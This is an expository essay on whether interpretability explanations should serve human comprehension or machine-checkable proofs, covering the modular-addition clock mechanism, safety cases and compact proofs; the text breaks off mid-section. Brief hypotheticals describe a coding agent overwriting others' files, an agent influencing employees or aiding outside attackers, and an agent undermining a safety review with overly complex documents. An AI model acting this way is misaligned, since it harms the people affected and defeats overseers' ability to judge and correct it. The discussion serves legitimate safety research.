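# Human comprehension or machine-checkable explanation as the goal of neural network interpretability

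## What an explanation of a network is, and what it means to check one

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Most people in the field have assumed that these explanations are meant to help human readers understand the network better. Others aim for explanations that only a program needs to read, such as a formal proof that software can verify. The same work can often serve both aims for small networks, but large ones may require different work for each. People disagree about these aims partly because they mean different things by an explanation and by checking it.

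A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the function's layout and a training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down how the network should solve its task. The trained network processes an input through several layers of multiplication and addition, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or the computation.

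*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know every weight in a network exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter any activation at will, but still do not understand the system. It compares this access to that of a physicist who knew all the fundamental particles and forces and could measure and move each atom. Networks are hard to understand because their features are not labelled. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), features seldom coincide with neurons, the network's single units, and many neurons respond to several kinds of feature at once. Researchers therefore have to guess at features and then test their guesses.

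### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost completely how one small network operates. They trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must return their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so that 100 and 50 give 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those quickly but began to answer the unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 rounds of training, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The layer sizes imply a little over 200,000 weights. Printed out, these would fill hundreds of pages, and a reader could not tell from them how the network adds.

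This is the explanation written for a human reader. The network works like a clock with 113 marks on its face. It rotates the hand by the first number and then by the second, so the hand ends up at their sum, and passing the top of the clock subtracts 113. For every candidate answer, the network winds the hand back by that amount and scores how close it comes to the top. It does this on five clocks at once, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit, and adds up the scores. One clock would not be enough, because on the clock that moves 14 marks per unit, an answer that is wrong by 8 leaves the hand only one mark from the top (8 times 14 is 112) and scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Over all five clocks, weighted equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

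The network represents each input number as the position of a clock hand, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. Both values rise and fall in waves as the number grows. The network combines the two inputs, a and b, using the trigonometric identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), where w sets how far the hand turns when the input increases by one.

The same explanation can also take the form of a claim for a program to test:

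For all a, b and c from 0 to 112, the network's score for answer c is within a stated error of the sum of αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, where each αₖ is a fixed number.

Nanda and colleagues fitted this formula and found that it accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss (the measure of error that training tries to lower) considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. A checker, a program that decides whether a proof or explanation is valid, could run all of these tests without using the idea of a clock, but someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Explaining 95% of the variance might be enough for a curious scientist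 but not for an engineer who needs a guarantee.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if it also predicts the activations at each layer, which is harder to achieve because two different methods can produce the same sums. The formula above concerns only outputs. Nanda and colleagues also checked ten directions in the middle layer's activations where their account predicts a pure wave in a + b, and the predicted wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance there.

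In a much cruder check, a program runs the network on all 12,769 inputs and compares each answer with the true sum. This shows whether the network adds correctly, but not why. Compact proofs, which are formal proofs about a network's behaviour that are shorter than such a run, must use some of the network's structure to be short.

A person can also fail in the opposite way, by seeing why something would be true when it is false. The clock paragraph would be just as easy to follow if the network did not work that way. In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Carl Craver (2014) imagines a lecturer who teaches that black holes inside the cell cause nerve impulses; the students follow him and repeat it in the exam. He also imagines an accurate lecture that leaves the class confused. So it helps to distinguish explanation from comprehension, since either can succeed where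 the other fails. An explanation is an artefact (a text, diagram, program or formal object) that accounts for a network's behaviour. Comprehension is the state of a person who grasps that artefact well enough to make predictions from it, question it and use it.

The clock account explains particular trained networks and does not cover every way a network might learn to add. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions work that found algorithms without these identities in models that lack attention, the component that moves information between positions in a transformer. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same wave mechanism in a very different kind of network, which generates images of the answer.

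### Explainable at any size

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that no network is too complex to explain. They take four standard philosophical accounts of explanation and show for each that added complexity never turns an explanation into a non-explanation. In one of these accounts, explanation by deduction, an outcome is explained when it follows from a law together with some observations. Replacing the law with a long list of more detailed laws that jointly entail it makes the argument harder to understand, but the outcome still follows, so the argument is still an explanation. They apply this to a medical network with 18 layers that grades breast tissue density from mammograms. The network's classification of an image follows from all its weights, the numbers in the image and the rule that an image goes to its most probable class.

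On the accounts that Erasmus and colleagues survey, understanding requires both an explanation and some fit between that explanation and a particular person. Complexity can destroy the fit, and a radiologist who uses a network may not understand what its engineer does. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning an explanation into a more understandable one. One can restrict it to fewer cases, replace it with a simpler approximation, or look for a shorter deduction from the same premises. In these terms, the 200,000 weights and the arithmetic that uses them already explain every answer of the modular addition network, and the five clocks are an interpretation of that explanation by approximation.

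Defenders of the thesis admit that it counts many bad explanations as explanations. Those who hold that an explanation is good only for a given audience would not accept this. The thesis also has a practical problem. Every network comes with its list of weights, so if that list is an explanation, "explainable" no longer distinguishes one network from another, and a regulator's demand for explainable systems would rule nothing out. Still, the argument is right about the effect of size. As networks grow, an artefact that accounts for their behaviour remains available, but it becomes doubtful whether anyone can comprehend it.

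### How the human got into the definition

The usual definition of interpretability excludes explanations that only a machine can read. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined it as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Surveys adopted this wording, including *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* by Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020). Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, also judged the relevance of an interpretation relative to a human audience.

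Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, or fully specify a notion of fairness, so a person examines the system's reasoning to catch what the formal statement left out. They thought explanation was unnecessary where a problem is well studied and the system has worked well in practice, as with aircraft collision avoidance. If the human's role is to catch such omissions, the case for a human reader is strong where there is a specification gap, a difference between the formal statement and what people meant by it, and weaker where someone can state the desired property in full.

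The strictest proposed standard for how much of a model a person must take in is simulatability, which Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes as a person being able to contemplate the entire model at once. For full understanding, he suggests, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but human capacity is limited enough that its plausible meanings differ by only a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a linear model with enough terms or a deep enough decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

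The modular addition network fails this test, because a person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about three days to compute a single sum. The clock account passes, because a person can score a candidate answer by computing five cosines on a pocket calculator. An explanation can therefore be required to be simulatable even when the network is not, though a person who simulates the explanation learns about the network only as far as the explanation is faithful.

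Some people who use the human-centred definition apply it less strictly. Zhang and colleagues count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although it may overwhelm a developer and nobody could simulate it in their head. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. They hope that people will gain this ability, but a program could satisfy the definition as written.

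### Structures in the world, or something for a mind

An older dispute in the philosophy of science underlies these definitions. On the ontic account, an explanation is the structure in the world that causes or makes up the phenomenon. Craver quotes Wesley Salmon, who held that explanations exist whether or not anyone discovers them, and adds that some phenomena may have explanations even though they are too complex for us ever to understand. Texts and models count as explanations when they describe those structures correctly. On the epistemic account, explaining is something that minds do with representations. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, whom Craver opposes, call it "essentially a cognitive activity". *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016) rejects the ontic account outright because what one explains is always a particular representation of the phenomenon, within a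 particular research programme.

The ontic account suits machine-checkable explanation better than the epistemic account does. If an artefact explains by matching the mechanism, a program can test the match without any reader. But the program must test more than prediction, because Craver insists that prediction is not enough for explanation. Researchers use brain scanners to infer neural activity from blood oxygen, yet the oxygen does not explain the activity, because the activity causes the change in oxygen. A checker that compared only outputs could pass a model that predicts without explaining in this way. The epistemic account favours comprehension, since on that view an artefact that informs nobody has not yet explained anything, although the account does not obviously require the mind being informed to be human.

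The ontic account allows for explanations without readers, but people do not divide over it as neatly as that suggests. It would directly support the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues, but they do not rely on it, because those who call for explainable AI want something that a scientist can give them, and a structure that merely exists is no use to them. A person may also accept the account and still want explanations that readers can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside networks, as a search for ontic explanations. They class *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) as non-ontic because it explains the late jump in the modular addition network by a hypothesised efficiency of its circuits. Yet they also say that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes, and that their field can succeed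 only if humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn.

### Three jobs for an explanation

Much depends on what the explanation is for. It may give assurance that a property holds, insight into why the network behaves as it does, or help in changing the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention guarantees about performance, scientific curiosity and crude interventions. The longer list of aims in Sharkey and colleagues, from monitoring to editing a model's parameters, fits roughly into the same three categories.

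Running all 12,769 inputs through the modular addition network is quick, so nobody needs the explanation in terms of clocks to be sure how the network behaves. A language model has far too many possible inputs to run them all, so assurance about the rest would have to come from an explanation.

The clock explanation was worth the effort because it gave an insight into training that no test of inputs against outputs would have revealed. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could track them through training. They found that the network built its wave mechanism between roughly rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while its answers on unseen pairs were still poor. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training cleared away the memorised answers.

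Deleting the unused frequencies lowered the network's error. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) applies the idea to design, using architectures meant to leave less room for memorising so that training can skip the memorisation phase. A program could have found the useful deletion without anyone understanding it, by removing frequencies one at a time and measuring the error, though a person first had to think of looking at frequencies.

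## The case that a person must understand the explanation

Four arguments support requiring that a person understand the explanation, and each concerns a different reader: a scientist who wants insight, a reviewer looking for dangers, an official who signs a decision, and a profession that has to keep its skills. If one argument fails, the others can still hold.

### Understanding takes place in a mind

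In *No Understanding without Explanation*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2013) defends the "simple view" that a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. On this view, the students who follow Craver's lecturer on black holes do not understand nerve impulses, because his account is false. Knowing a true explanation is not enough either. Strevens imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but cannot see how. This person does not understand Kepler's laws.

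Suppose a proof checker verifies a long formal proof that a network never produces a certain output. The engineer who ran the checker has excellent grounds for believing the conclusion, but may have no idea why the network behaves that way.

In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), Strevens argues that grasping something is being able to recognise it. He describes a biology student who memorises the formulas for "effective population", an adjusted figure that modellers use in place of the real number of organisms because their models falsely assume random mating. The student gets the exercises right without knowing why the number needs adjusting. Henk de Regt proposes a similar test in *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, where a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The clock account of the modular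 addition network meets this test. Anyone who has grasped it can say at once that the network will score the candidate answers to 100 + 0 and to 50 + 50 almost identically, because the hand ends up in the same place. Someone who has only the list of weights would have to calculate both sets of scores.

The mind that understands an explanation may not have to be human. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability, not an experience or a state of mind. A person who understands something can make correct inferences about it, including what would have happened if things had been different. A program might qualify under this view, as it might under the definition that Sharkey and colleagues use. Treating understanding as an ability also gives some protection against self-deception, because scientists and laypeople take the feeling of understanding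 as a sign that an explanation is correct, as Trout (2002) observes in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*.

Those who think a person must understand the explanation can reply that people do science for their own understanding. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, count understanding nature among the aims of science. An AI system that understood networks perfectly but reported only its conclusions would do little to help researchers understand them. This is a good reason for scientists to want readable explanations, but not for a company that only wants its product to be safe.

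### Dangers that nobody specified

The argument from danger builds on Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incomplete specifications. A checker tests only the statement people give it. Suppose a team proves that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) never deletes a file outside its own folder. The proof can be correct even if the agent overwrites other people's files with blanks, because nobody thought to include overwriting in the statement. Someone who read an account of how the agent chooses its actions might notice that it treats every file as free to overwrite, and would recognise the danger without having listed it beforehand.

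*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which people found omissions in this way. They had drafted a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting) for a coding agent at an imaginary company. When they compared it with a British security agency's report on the risks from human insiders, they found dangers that the draft had left out, such as an agent that influences employees or obtains access to data for an outside attacker. They were reading a safety argument rather than an explanation of a network's internals, so the trial only indirectly supports reading networks.

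The argument also depends on a competent reader seeing the relevant part of the explanation, and user studies are needed to test whether readable explanations help people catch errors. Even if they do, a person may need to catch a given error only once. After someone notices the overwriting, the team can add it to the formal statement, and a checker can test every later version of the agent against that statement. The argument therefore supports having people read explanations at some stage, particularly when a system is new, but it does not show that people must read all of them.

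### Answering for a decision

A woman whose bank refuses her a loan can contest the decision if she knows it depended on her recorded income, because she can show that the record is wrong. If the bank tells her only that a program has verified its model's compliance with the lending rules, she has nothing to dispute, even if the statement is true. The bank employee who has to defend the refusal is hardly better off. Park (2026) puts the point strongly in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on the decline of mathematical training in the United States: "A verdict that no human understands is a verdict no institution can stand behind." Park wants someone to be able to ask what a system optimised, what evidence it omitted and whether it answered the question people asked.

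This claim is too strong as stated. Courts already stand behind verdicts that depend on laboratory tests no judge could carry out. Accountability seems to require that the person in charge understands the decision as a whole and that someone competent can defend each part.

Barrett and colleagues, most of them from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, try to work out how much the person in charge must understand. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett's group thinks time pressure and AI-written documents are weakening this link, since a document can now look coherent without anyone having understood it.

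Their method requires the decision-maker to understand four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong, and why this is the right decision to consider. The decision-maker must show five capabilities for each.

| Capability | What the decision-maker must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace why the main claims follow from the evidence |
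| Explain | Retell the argument in their own words to someone who challenges it |
| Predict | Say what would happen to the argument if, for example, one piece of evidence weakened |
| Challenge | Raise plausible objections and spot simplifications that carry too much weight |
| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change to support the decision |

Experts write a document arguing that the available understanding is sufficient. The decision-maker then writes a personal statement that includes a list of everything they do not understand and whether the decision depends on each item.

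Barrett and colleagues do not report consulting people who make such decisions professionally. Four team members, with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy, tried out the method over 12 weeks by playing the expert and the decision-maker. In their main scenario, the head of a robotics company wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. The team could not make a satisfactory case for deploying the agent as first proposed, and they ended up narrowing the decision to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Writing the personal statements also forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding of material they had worked on directly.

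The team devised tests of understanding, such as defending the safety case without automated help or finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written output, but did not run them. The trial therefore shows that the method's developers can fill in its forms and learn something from doing so. It is unknown whether the method leads to better decisions. One reason to develop such tests is that an AI agent inside a company could interfere with the safety review, for instance by producing documents too complex for the decision-maker to follow. Barrett and colleagues regard tests of understanding as a defence against documents optimised to be accepted.

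The method does not require the decision-maker to understand the inside of a network. It allows what Barrett and colleagues call warranted deference, where the decision-maker cannot reconstruct a part of the argument but knows what role that part plays and can say why its producers deserve trust. In one of their sample register entries, the decision-maker understands the role of an evaluation but not its inner workings, which is acceptable because the decision depends only on the result.

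A machine-checked proof could enter the register on the same terms, with a note on why the checker is reliable. So accountability is compatible with explanations that only machines read, as long as a person understands the case around them. Barrett and colleagues admit that they do not know what would justify a long chain of deference, in which a chief executive relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. If no engineer understands the explanation either, the engineers in turn rely on a program.

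### People who can no longer judge the machines

Park's main worry is whether there will be enough people who can judge an AI system at all. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and put it into a form that other mathematicians could follow. In Park's view, the proof became knowledge that others could build on only because there were people trained to understand it.

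Park says the same about the modular addition network. Researchers could decode it because they recognised waves and trigonometric identities. A reader without that mathematics could have examined the same weights for years and found nothing. Comprehension thus depends on an ability that people must already have. Park argues that they acquire it through years of supervised practice, which no archive can replace.

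Park's evidence that the ability is declining comes from doctoral admissions. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and the University of Chicago announced a 30% reduction in its doctoral intake. Park attributes this to budget cuts and restructuring as well as to the idea that machines make human mathematicians unnecessary, so the figures do not show that automation erodes skill. The essay supports that claim with analogies, such as the engineers at an automated treatment plant who must still understand water chemistry, and cites no studies of people who came to depend on AI.

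Park nevertheless wants more machine checking, and proposes that an AI system doing consequential reasoning should have to state the critical claims in a form that independent programs can verify. Park concedes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question, and adds that trained people translated the libraries behind formal verification line by line from human mathematics. A country that followed this advice would use checkers for individual claims and keep a community of people able to choose the claims and judge the results. Those people would need practice, which is a reason for them to keep reading some explanations of networks even where a checker would be enough.

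### Whether other means would do

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan objects that interpretability is usually a means to something else. People want, for example, to justify a decision or avoid discrimination, and they may be able to do so without understanding the algorithm. If they describe the difficulty as a lack of interpretability, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and stop looking for others.

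In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem insofar as it may undermine two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. He also examines reliabilism, an alternative to explanation that bases trust in a model on how reliably it gets things right.

Krishnan is right for many uses. A bank that wants to know whether its model refuses women more often than men with the same finances can count the refusals, and it will learn more from the count than from a description of the model's features. But this works because the bank can name what it is worried about and measure it. Nobody can count instances of a danger that nobody has thought of, and a model's good record is weak evidence of how it will behave in circumstances unlike those the record covers.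 The objection also doesn't apply to scientists, whose goal is understanding itself.

The objection is strongest against the argument from accountability. An official can explain and defend an audit of outcomes without knowing how the network works, much as the decision-maker in the trial by Barrett and colleagues can defer on how an evaluation works. A person still has to understand the audit and its limits.

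### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Calls for human comprehension are of little use if people cannot understand large networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that "the generalising algorithms learned by neural networks are human-understandable". A network generalises when it uses structure in its training data to handle new cases, so the principle does not cover answers it has memorised.

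The strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as its implicit knowledge falls within "some explanatory complexity class". The weak form claims this only for most important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for a result like the one showing that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, but they leave the definition of the class to future work. This gap is serious because the strong form would be true by definition if someone defined the class as those intelligences that people can understand.

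Ayonrinde and Jaburi call some version of the principle a precondition of mechanistic interpretability because a network may use what they call alien concepts. These concepts matter to the network's computation, but no explanation can make them comprehensible to a person. They differ from concepts that people lack but could learn with effort or a good translation. If most of a network's concepts were alien, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say, it is unclear how researchers could proceed. They offer no argument that the principle is true, and they suggest that a convincing case against even the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

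The precondition applies to research that aims at human comprehension. Researchers who want machine-checkable explanations would lose less if the principle were false, but they would need a way to find explanations without human guesses about features.

In its strong form, the claim is that people could understand these systems given enough time and the help of concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for concise explanations, so they clearly mean more than working through the multiplications by hand. If that counted as understanding, the claim would be true of any network and would show very little. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 32,000 years to get a single word from a network with a trillion weights, each used once per word, and would still not see why that word came out. But concise explanations may not exist,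 and there are formal limits on how short an explanation can be.

The allowance of time matters less to science, which can spend a century on a hard problem, than to anyone who must spot a danger before it does harm or sign off on a decision this month. To be useful to them, the principle would have to include a reader and a deadline, for example that a trained engineer can understand most of what matters in a given network within the three months before its release. If the engineer fails and the decision depends on the gap in understanding, the method of Barrett and colleagues offers three options: close the gap, defer to someone else on stated grounds, or treat it as a reason not to decide.

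## Proofs about networks that a computer can check

Even if no engineer can understand a network before its release, a proof might still give assurance about its behavior, as long as the proof takes much less computation than running the network on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) showed on a very small network that some knowledge of the mechanism can make a proof take millions of times less computation than such a run.

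### From an explanation to a guaranteed score

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number, b. The second is a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network then proves that the network is correct on at least a fraction b of inputs.

Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and the tightness of the bound b by dividing it by the true accuracy, so a perfect bound scores 1. A program that always returns zero gives a very short proof, but the proof shows only that accuracy is at least zero. Trying every input gives a perfect bound but makes the proof very long. Knowledge of the mechanism is useful if it leads to a program that runs quickly and gives a nearly exact bound.

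Gross and colleagues build their understanding of the network into the program, whereas Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, supply the explanation as a separate input. Their verifier takes the weights and an explanation and must return a valid lower bound even if the explanation is false. A false explanation can make the bound too low to be useful, but nobody has to trust whoever wrote the explanation to rely on the bound.

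A person still has to check the general arguments once for each type of network, because Gross and colleagues wrote them in ordinary mathematics, some only as sketches. The arguments also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave that difference to future work.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In their main experiment, Gross and colleagues trained a network to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average these were right on 99.92% of inputs.

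Each network has a single attention layer, which assigns a weight to each of the four numbers and copies them in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 60 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of 50, and the output is almost entirely a copy of the largest number. The copying fails for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

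The first reduction in computation is possible because attention takes a weighted average. Consider the input 17, 5, 60, 32. The 17 and the 5 are distractions, and a mixture of the two can do no more harm than the worse one repeated. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right whenever 60 and 32 appear with only one of the other numbers, as in 17, 17, 60, 32 and 5, 5, 60, 32, it is also right on the original input. The program therefore needs to try only inputs with at most three different numbers. There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number no bigger than it and a third number below it, and for each the program tries a few different counts of the third number. It always assumes the worst order, which weakens the result only slightly because the network almost ignores order. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of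 the range of numbers.

Proofs that need less computation don't go through the triples. How much attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last, so the program can work out the worst effects of the last number and of the distractions separately, then add them. It treats all numbers well below the largest as one group. If another number is too close to the largest, it counts the input as wrong.

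Adding separate worst cases can make a lower bound looser than necessary. Suppose one part of a network adds a number y to a score and another part subtracts it. The total is always 0, but a program that finds the worst case of each part separately may take y as 0 in one and 63 in the other, and get −63. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before they look for worst cases. This doubled their bound with about the same amount of computation.

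| Proof | What the program relies on | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (mean of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it tries every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Mixed distractions are no worse than repeated ones | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Attention hardly depends on the last number | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | The same | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
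| Sub-cubic with the cheapest estimates | Attention follows one simple pattern, and the last number has little direct effect on the output | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Of the 102 proof strategies tried, the worst guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero. The cubic proof also works for longer inputs. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

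### Grading an explanation without a judge

Gross and colleagues argue that short proofs with tight bounds require understanding. To test this, they counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained, that is, how many the program has to look up instead of deriving from the proposed mechanism. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, the cubic proof 2¹⁴, and the even shorter proofs 2¹² or 2¹³. But looking numbers up takes operations, so the count is partly another measure of proof length, which makes the evidence weaker.

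A better test compares proofs of the same length. Several of the proofs that take little computation assume that the network's attention follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This assumption fits some of the 151 networks better than others, and the bounds were tighter where it fit better. In the simplest of these proofs, how well the assumption fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

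Grading an explanation only by the tightness of its bound would be misleading. Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding had looser bounds because they were shorter and discarded more detail. Brute force has the tightest bound and uses no understanding. An explanation rates higher if it gives a tighter bound than its rivals do with a proof of similar length, or the same bound with a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity.

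Wu and colleagues used such a grade to settle a disagreement between two research groups about how networks learn to combine rearrangements. Each network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must name the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that such networks turn the rearrangements into matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that the neurons instead sort rearrangements into families, such as all those that move the first object to the third place. Wu's group proposed a third explanation that accounts for both sets of observations.

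Their verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It works out the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer. Under the new explanation this margin is the same for every pair of rearrangements, so a single run is enough.
3. It limits how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible departure. The real network must be right on all of these.

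On 100 trained networks, the verifier based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The verifier based on the explanation in terms of families guaranteed 0% for every network. Stander and colleagues had tested that explanation by altering activations and watching the effect, with encouraging results. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on a network that could not work that way, the results still seemed to support the explanation, so these experiments did not distinguish between the two explanations as the bound did.

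It also exposed gaps in the new explanation. For roughly half the networks, the bound was close to zero, although brute force showed that they answered correctly. After the proofs failed, Wu and colleagues examined these networks and found that many departed from the proposed mechanism, which they had not noticed before. Some, for instance, lacked neurons that the mechanism requires.

Although a program can give a high score on its own, a person has to work out what a low score means. Wu and colleagues do not regard a low score as strong evidence against an explanation, because the person who turns the explanation into a program may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The explanation in terms of families contained correct observations and still scored zero.

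The grade also doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the explanation. The verifier would grade an explanation from an AI system the same way, even if no person could follow it. In these experiments, though, people found every explanation and wrote every program.

### Errors that cancel in the network but not in the proof

Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices (tables of numbers). Take two of them, E and Q. Each consists of a simple pattern that the researchers understand and a small remainder that looks like noise, so E = E₁ + e and Q = Q₁ + q. Their product is

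EQ = E₁Q₁ + E₁q + eQ₁ + eq.

A short proof works with E₁Q₁ and needs a limit on the other three terms. The program can measure the sizes of e and q with little computation. In the real network their effects have mixed signs and largely cancel, but to prove this the program would have to multiply out the matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. Otherwise it must assume that every error pushes towards a wrong answer. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 100. The next matrix then multiplies this overestimate and adds a remainder of its own.

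This happened even in the one-layer network. When Gross and colleagues multiplied the matrices that determine attention and approximated the product by one simple pattern, the error was small. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst case, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guaranteed accuracy was trivial. They suspect that there is often no short reason a person could understand why the noise in a network doesn't build up. If so, a proof about a deep network has to be either very long or very loose. They suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, as the Alignment Research Center, one of their funders, does with heuristic explanations.

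Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, met a similar difficulty. The clock account of modular addition describes the waves that enter and leave the network's middle layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues worked this out for a related network that adds numbers from 0 to 58. It averages the two clock hands, so the result points halfway between them, and the neurons must then double the angle. They do so by estimating the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the exact area is

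∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, k sets how far the hand turns per unit, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the clock's score for the candidate answer c.

The program computes, without trying any inputs, an upper bound on the difference between the rectangles' total area and the true area. For the four frequencies in the main network, the bounds on relative error were 48% to 70%, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose partly because a stretch of the curve with too many rectangles often lies next to one with too few, so their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to account for this cancellation. The bounds cover only the layer's error and do not show that the network's answers are right.

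The work did improve people's understanding of the network. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice the frequency. Without it, the network should do badly on pairs of hands that point in opposite directions, because their average is almost zero. Gross and colleagues, by contrast, report that their proofs led to no new kind of insight.

### Guarantees for readable features

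Researchers have since used a different kind of proof on larger networks. These proofs cover all inputs close to a chosen one, rather than bounding accuracy over all inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies this approach to image networks. Its algorithms search for a circuit, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour, and guarantee that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs.

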